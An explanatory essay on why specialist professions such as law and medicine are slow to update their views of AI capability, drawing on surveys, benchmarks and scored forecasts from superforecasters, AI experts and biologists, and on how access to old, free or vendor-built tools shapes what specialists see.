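# Why specialist professions are slow to update on what AI can do

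## What it means for a profession to lag behind AI

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. They reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and within about three years many doctors, lawyers and accountants were using them at work. The models kept improving throughout, and people with full-time jobs in other fields have had trouble keeping up. AI insiders, who build or study machine-learning systems professionally, often complain that specialists (trained members of any other profession or research field) talk about AI as it was a year or two ago. OpenAI calls a related problem "capability overhang". *OpenAI warns that artificial intelligence can do more than most people imagine* (2026), an article on the technology site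 Računalniške novice, explained the term as the gap between what the tools can do and how most people use them.

The complaint that a profession lags behind AI mixes up several problems. The profession might misjudge what AI can do, judge it correctly but not use it, or use it every day and get very little out of it.

### Capability, belief, use and practical effect

A lawyer whose firm bans chatbots might test every new model on made-up contracts in her own time and know which clauses it will misread. A doctor might have used AI for a year to transcribe his dictated notes from every visit, yet think of it as a good typist and never have asked it for a diagnosis.

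Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it on a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. It is the same for the doctor and the lawyer, because it is what frontier models, the best models of the day, can do with a contract or a set of symptoms. The one who believes AI is more capable uses it less. Practical effect is what changes in real work when people use the system. The doctor may save a few minutes each day, while nothing changes for the lawyer's clients.

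Belief lag is the gap between what current AI can do and what a group thinks it can do, while use lag is the gap between what it can do and what the group uses it for. The lawyer has hardly any belief lag but an almost total use lag. The doctor's belief lag may be large, and he also has a use lag if a frontier model could help with his diagnoses.

The lawyer has many real counterparts. *Unapproved AI use is widespread in UK law firms*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a British tribunal's ruling that using unapproved AI tools on client work permanently waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep dealings with a lawyer secret. A firm can ban chatbots for that reason alone, however good it thinks they are. Staff may still use them despite a ban. In a survey of only 100 practitioners that the article reports, 59% of fee earners admitted to using unapproved tools for client work. A firm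 that bans chatbots may also use other kinds of AI. *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology had used AI products made for lawyers in 2025.

Lawyers who avoid AI mostly give reasons other than doubts about its abilities. *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) reports that 62% of attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier, and that non-users most often cited ethical concerns (59%). *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (LawNext, 2026) covers an industry survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, which found that 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work while only 46% of firms had adopted them. More respondents named data security as a significant barrier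 to adoption by firms (46%) than lack of trust in the results (39%). Of these reasons, only distrust of the results is clearly a belief about what AI can do, and that belief may be accurate.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. Another 9% did not know which AI tools their practice offered. About a quarter had received no training in AI, and only 11% of those who had some described it as "a lot". A rising rate of use is therefore weak evidence that physicians know the technology well, though these figures do not prove that their beliefs about it are wrong.

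People can overestimate or underestimate what AI can do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes both errors by comparing α, how effectively a larger AI model's scale turns into better performance on a task, with α̂, the user's estimate of α. When α̂ is greater than α, the user over-perceives the AI's capability and checks its work too little; when α̂ is smaller, the user under-perceives it. Belief lag is under-perception that arises because the AI improved and the user's belief didn't change. Over-perception is also common among professionals. Some of the decision-makers in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) had so little contact with modern machine learning that they struggled to tell a good model from a bad one, which can lead to adoption out of overconfidence.

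Liking AI is also different from using it. Lawyers used AI more in 2026 than in 2025, but Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that frequent users at law firms had become less enthusiastic. In the survey, 44% saw both pros and cons, whereas 73% had been positive a year earlier. They may have been disappointed, or they may have come to understand AI better.

Practical effect is the hardest of the four to know, since people are poor judges of how long their own work takes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that drafts a doctor's notes from the consultation, computer logs showed that providers saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most providers reported saving hours per week. The logs covered only heavy users and the survey covered everyone, but heavy users would be expected to save more than the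 rest, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report*, only 18% of respondents said that their organization measured the return on its AI tools.

### What to measure a lag against

Judging whether a belief about AI is out of date requires some measure of what current AI can do. Three measures are in common use, and a specialist who dislikes the result can reasonably object to each.

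A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, with the hardest in Tier 4. Checkable answers leave little room for subjective judgment in scoring. But the companies that sell the models publish many of the scores and choose which to include. In *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*, heise online pointed out that several of OpenAI's results for that model came with no figures for competitors. Specialists can also question how relevant exam-like problems are to their work.

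Expert rating answers that last objection, at least partly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks based on their real work, across 44 occupations. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation looked at the request and the unlabeled results, some by a human professional and some by AI models, and ranked them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human on 47.6% of tasks. (It counts in OpenAI's favor that it published a test on which a rival came first.)

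The paper lists most of the test's weaknesses. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some models were recognizable by their style. Each task came with its full context in a single request, whereas in an ordinary job much of the work is finding out what the client wants. The test also left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to people. Different versions of the test can also give surprising results. On an adaptation of GDPval by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale of Elo, the chess rating system, a 45-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 56 of 100 comparisons. A professional who preferred the older model for office work in September 2026 was therefore not obviously lagging behind AI.

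The remaining yardstick is a resolved forecast, one whose outcome is now known. Forecasters have to commit themselves before anyone can tell them the answer, but both the questions and the recorded outcomes can be flawed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a long-term panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. A critic complained in *A major flaw* that one of the panel's questions made respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress with no option for "none of these". According to comments under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after readers found an error in a question's framing. Recorded outcomes can also change. When Epoch AI first compared forecasts with results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a test of computer use was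 60% and the outcome was 66.3%. Epoch later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

### How to score a forecast

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in January one economist gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain test by December, and another gives 20%. If AI passes, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than always answering 50%.

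Squaring the difference rewards honesty. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by rounding up to 100%.

It takes a batch of predictions to judge whether a forecaster is lagging behind AI, because a single unlikely result can happen by chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If those numbers were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it managed nine of the ten, the forecaster probably underestimated AI, even though no single prediction was absurd.

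Many published predictions carry no probability, so they can only be scored by counting hits, and the count depends on the scoring rules. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. When the forecast is a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the simplest check is how far the median forecast was from the result. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (a forecast of 40% against a result of 40.7%) and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

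### How far a belief moves

A person's belief before seeing new evidence is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. The learning rate is the share of the distance from the prior to the evidence that the person covers. Say a tax advisor thinks that AI can do 20% of her tasks to a professional standard, reads a careful study that puts the figure at 60%, and then says 30%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so her learning rate is 0.25. At 0 she would have ignored the study, and at 1 she would have adopted its figure outright. (Engineers use the same phrase for a setting in the training of AI models, which is unrelated.)

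A low learning rate can be reasonable. If the advisor has good grounds for her prior, or if the study tested simpler returns than hers, moving a quarter of the way may be about right. But a rate that drops whenever the evidence concerns her own profession would look bad.

Calculating a learning rate also requires a known figure that people's estimates should move towards, and often there is none. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale and did so again nine months later. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Nobody can convert these changes into learning rates until AI's actual impact by 2040 is known.

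### How quickly a view goes stale

Even someone who updates fully on new evidence, with a learning rate of 1, can soon be out of date. In autumn 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best model matched or beat professionals on 47.6% of the GDPval tasks. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for the new model. If a tax advisor had fully accepted the first result and not checked again for those six months, their estimate would have been 37 points too low, even though they had made no error of reasoning.

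AI improved even faster in mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in April 2026. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which left the test almost useless for telling new models apart. OpenAI also said the model had helped solve long-standing open mathematical problems. So it matters a great deal when a specialist last looked closely at AI, and a survey of opinion needs a date beside every number.

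### Four explanations, and one to rule out

Specialists may be slow to update for four main reasons. They may be judging AI by old or free versions, or by vendors' professional products, which are built on an AI model whose version, settings and limits the user cannot see or change. They may accept that AI is good at other people's work but discount the evidence about their own. Their institutions, from insurers to regulators, may slow the spread of AI through the profession even where individual members know what the tools can do. Or they may be right to be cautious, because mistakes in their fields can have serious consequences and test scores leave out much of the job.

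All four assume that specialists lag more than other people do, which needs checking first. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, in human working time, that AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by the evaluator METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, which passed the public's forecast for December and came within half an hour of the other two. If the people who follow AI most closely fall behind this easily, we may need no special explanation for why doctors or lawyers do too.

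## How well specialists have forecast AI

Scored forecasts by practicing doctors, lawyers or tax advisors are hard to find. Most people who have published numerical AI forecasts with dates are AI researchers, policy researchers and superforecasters. The main exception is biologists, who have forecast AI's performance in their own field. These forecasts are enough to check whether specialists lag behind what AI can do, and whether AI insiders do too.

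### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically academics, lab researchers or think-tank staff. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type. They could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

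By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects), QuALITY (comprehension questions on long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

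| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But if these figures are, as seems natural, the chances of AI doing at least this well this soon, a well-calibrated group's forecasts should average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were below 50% on all four. If the Olympiad question is scored as a yes or no, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has one of 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. However, four questions is a small sample, and they are far from independent because the same improvements in language models raised AI's results on all of them.

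The "domain experts" here are probably AI experts, because the Institute compared superforecasters with experts who answered questions within their own field. If so, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters, who are generalists, but they still gave the results only about one chance in four (24.6%). The tournament provides no evidence on how far specialists in other fields lag behind either group.

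The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, which counts against the simple explanation that cautious, educated people underestimate every new technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

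In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. So the experts' smaller error on AI is weak evidence that knowing a field helps people forecast it. They may just be more optimistic about their own field's technology.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual forecasters did not beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was about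 one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

### Virologists on AI in virology

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory research. The Institute asked when AI would pass certain thresholds, and how each would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. One threshold was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting.

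*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect AI models to match top-performing human virologists until after 2030. The Institute then worked with the biosecurity organization SecureBio to test this, and found that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, already matched the top performers.

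This is one of the clearest cases of belief lag in the forecasting literature, and it affected the experts' other estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but raised it to 1.5% when asked to suppose that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026. AI had already matched them before then. By the experts' own reasoning, their original estimate was up to five times too low because they were mistaken about the current state of AI. The superforecasters also mostly expected the match after 2030, so biologists were not the only ones who made this mistake.

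The other study of virologists' forecasts found the opposite. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several large language models. Both had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks with minimal instruction. Some of the models ran without their biosecurity safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) calls this the largest public randomized trial of its kind, and the researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance.

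Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted the share of novices who would finish all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
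| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

About five novices succeeded without AI and about four with it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, but it could not have missed the benefit the virologists expected, which would have meant about 31 successes in the AI group.

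The ranking of the forecasters is less certain. The virologists forecast 40% for the AI group and everyone else forecast 20%, a difference with a p-value of 0.065. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the groups did not differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For the internet-only group, the virologists forecast 30% and the rest 10%, with a p-value of 0.179. The evidence for the superforecasters' lead over all the experts combined was weaker still, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest more than 75% of the time, so that order is likely but far from certain. None of the 15 most accurate forecasters was a virologist, though chance alone would have put about three there.

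The internet-only column suggests that most of the virologists' extra error came from overestimating novices rather than AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual share, and expected AI to add ten points, or a third more successes. The superforecasters expected AI to add eight points, which would have doubled the success rate. These increases are differences between medians, which need not match the difference a typical forecaster had in mind. The virologists may have overestimated novices because people who have done a task for years can forget how hard it was to learn. Still, every group expected AI to help, and the trial found no sign that it did.

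AI matched top virologists on a test in April 2025 but made no measurable difference to beginners in a trial that summer. The trial's researchers give two reasons why high test scores might not carry over. Written tests leave out hands-on skill and the tacit knowledge acquired at the bench. They also do not show whether a novice knows what to ask or can apply the answer during weeks of work. Within about a year, biologists had underestimated how well AI would do on the test and overestimated how much it would help beginners. These forecasts came from separate surveys, however, and the respondents may not have been the same.

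The forecasters did change their minds when they saw the trial's results. Their median forecast for the 2025 trial had been that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and 5.2% did. Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their median forecast was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for a repeat in 2030. In effect, they had moved more than nine-tenths of the way from their original forecast to the actual result. This is not a strict learning rate, because the two forecasts concern different years, but it suggests little stubbornness. They may even have moved too far, since they expected a year of better models to add less than two percentage points to the success rate.

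They changed their views on the wider danger much less. Twenty-six of the 65 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable if novices with chatbots are only one of many possible causes of such an outbreak.

### Asking the same people again

The outbreak question shows why it helps to ask the same forecasters again. When two different samples answer a year apart, their forecasts may differ because people changed their minds or because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore presents repeated questions to a consistent panel as a way to tell genuine updating from noise and to find out which experts update best.

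The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an attempt to do this. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, some of whom earned that title by being among the most accurate 2% in an earlier American government tournament. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Most of these experts either build AI or study its consequences, and none of the categories is for practicing doctors or lawyers.

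The panel's average ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026, but individual ratings changed more than the averages suggest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level.

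Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, starting 0.36 of a level below the experts and ending 0.17 below. Their most common choice shifted from AI as a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to a "technology of the century", like electricity, by spring 2026. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters were slower than AI experts to expect progress in 2022, but quicker than LEAP's experts to revise their forecasts in 2026. Because the Institute publishes each round of results, some superforecasters may have been moving towards the experts' views rather than responding to the evidence.

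Nobody can score the panel's ratings for 2040 yet, but some of its shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. While the survey was still open, a new model nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of 2026 on METR's measure of software tasks, and passed the public's. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 2.6 times the 3 hours and 6 minutes METR had just measured, and the latest model had just doubled the previous record.

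Experts did worse at forecasting progress on hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard part of the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

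A reader's comment under that article makes the miss look smaller. When the survey opened, each of the leading models had solved only one of the set's 15 problems, though together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. The experts' forecast of 14% means about two correct answers, so it was too low by three problems. That is still a clear underestimate, but with so few problems a little luck can change the percentage a lot.

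The reports on LEAP's two later waves do not repeat any earlier question, so they cannot be used to tell whether forecasters changed their minds, but they do show that the gap between the panel and the public remained. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension came close to meeting the forecast's terms but did not count, because the models had already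 been released. Wave 10, which ran until July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected rapid AI progress to bring large gains in health and wealth but almost none in life satisfaction.

### People who expected fast progress

The panel's members mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, while a group who took rapid progress for granted came much closer. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were AI insiders, or close to it, who had chosen to take part, and most had heard of the survey through posts on X or a newsletter about AI. Of the 421, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half thought that by 2030 machines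 would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Apart from the underestimates on computer use and hacking, the forecasters' median forecasts were good. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is the level of human experts, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, they were too optimistic, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%. They also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Many gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 81% of the ranges did, averaged over the five benchmarks.

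Part of this success was luck, at least on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score on that test from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because these errors offset each other. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

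They forecast benchmark scores well, but their record on other questions was mixed. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025; the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges included it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk from medium to high, which it did. That rating is the company's judgment of its own product, so it reflects capability more than practical effect.

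In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI-minded community's record as a whole. Nardo reviewed an essay about how AI might look by 2026 and judged that its technical forecasts had largely held up, while most of its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. Forecasters can extend a steady trend in computing power or test scores, but public opinion seldom follows such a trend.

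Some AI insiders have also expected too much of the technology itself. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. After data from the first half of 2026, they raised this to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but many of the forecasts above were too slow by a larger margin.

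### Eighteen months of forecasts

The widest comparison, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and Todd himself. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

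Todd is not a neutral scorer. In March 2025 he had published a long case that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, and the scorecard largely supports it. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he lists his own misses, and they are large. As a member of LEAP he forecast in August 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. This was bolder than most of the panel. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above average, and by his count AI reached 53% a year early. (That is higher than the 33% in the Institute's account, and the two may refer to different sets of problems.)

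He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something in between, and the faster progress lasted. He had also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. When scores double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in six months, and expects the same two points every six months, will forecast 8% after a further year. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 16%. The doubling has to slow down as the score nears 100%, but by then the cautious forecast is far behind. People can make this mistake without any prejudice against AI, simply because they are used to expecting the same gain in each period.

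Mathematics produced the largest misses. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In another survey, in December 2024, machine-learning researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for something similar. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September solution holds up, it is consistent with the experts' 60% forecast for 2040, but almost nobody had expected it within about a year.

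Todd's scorecard also covers the use of AI and its effects on the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

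### What an explanation has to fit

Superforecasters come near the bottom of Todd's ranking and at the top of the laboratory trial's, probably because they tend to expect less change than others do. That habit helped them forecast how novices would do in a laboratory but hurt their forecasts of test scores. A specialist who has seen several promised revolutions come to nothing may have the same habit, and would look wise or out of touch depending on the question.

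Specialists have made errors in both directions when forecasting AI, and an explanation of why they are slow to update has to account for both. Biologists underestimated how well AI could do on a test in their field, while virologists overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. General hostility to AI would explain the first error but not the second. The overestimate comes from one trial of one kind of work, and forecasts of AI's revenue and workplace use were mostly too low, so people do not consistently expect too much of AI in practice.

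The explanation also has to allow for nearly everyone being wrong. Most AI researchers expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, even though they can use the newest models and have no professional stake in AI being bad at law or medicine. Using older models and professional pride can therefore explain, at most, any further lag among specialists, and the forecasts don't measure how large that lag is. To measure it, doctors, lawyers and AI researchers would have to answer the same questions on the same date and list the models they had used.

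## The view that specialists see old, free or vendor-supplied tools

Many specialists may have outdated views of what AI can do because they have never used the best AI available. They may have tried a free chatbot a year or two ago, or they may use a product their employer bought, and they judge AI by these. On this view, they are reasoning sensibly from poor evidence, and they need better access rather than a different attitude.

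### Two groups talking past each other

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who has worked on AI at OpenAI and led it at Tesla, posted on X about why people disagree so much over what AI can do. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he described two groups. One had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The other used the newest models professionally for programming, mathematics or research, in tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code that let a model work on a computer for long stretches. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that Karpathy thought many people had let a single session with free ChatGPT settle their view.

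Karpathy also thought that someone who pays $200 a month for the best model, but uses it for searches, letters and advice, will miss most of the recent progress, because the gains have come mainly in technical work. He gave two reasons for this. The first is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the result, for instance by running tests on a program. A computer can't reliably check whether a letter to a bereaved client strikes the right tone. The second reason is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their staff on it.

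A specialist could therefore try every new model and still have a low opinion of AI. An employment lawyer who tests each one by asking it for a letter to a client is using the kind of task on which AI has improved least, and may fairly report that little has changed.

Specialists can also use an old model without realizing it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product, though people might expect an AI they can talk to to be the smartest. When users asked voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, it answered April 2024. Models can be wrong about their own cutoff, but Willison took the answer as a sign that the model dated from the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A doctor who talked to voice mode on the drive to work in April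 2026 could truthfully have said that she had used AI that morning, so asking specialists when they last used AI will not reveal this problem.

Few people pay for better access. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly one in 18. Doctors and lawyers are probably more likely to pay than most people, and some get access through work, though that has its own problems.

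### From the laboratory to the user

A mathematician with a subscription can try a new model on a problem the day it comes out. A hospital doctor or a lawyer at a large firm usually has to wait while other people decide on release, integration, purchase, configuration and permitted uses. Each decision can keep the doctor or lawyer from seeing some of what the model can do.

AI companies decide who gets their models first. OpenAI first previewed its Sol model to trusted partners and selected organizations, Axios reports, while Anthropic limited Mythos, a more powerful counterpart to its public Fable model, to a small number of trusted organizations. Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under US export controls. Specialists may therefore read about abilities they cannot check.

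A vendor then builds a model into a product, adding databases, instructions and an interface. Unless the vendor says which model is inside, the user cannot tell, and the choice matters. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, made a test of more than 1,200 legal tasks. According to Blockchain News' *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. A lawyer whose product ran on the Google model would have seen about a ninth as many finished tasks as a lawyer whose product ran on Opus. (The low figures don't mean that the drafts were poor. Experts wrote about 75,000 criteria, or some 62 per task, and a model passed a task only if it met every one. If the criteria were independent of each other, a model that met 96% of them would pass only about 8% of the tasks.)

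Vendors also limit their tools on purpose. Legal products often search only the vendor's own database, which makes their sources more reliable but leaves out the open web. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared legal research products with ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT cited better sources on only one type of question, the type that required the most up-to-date information.

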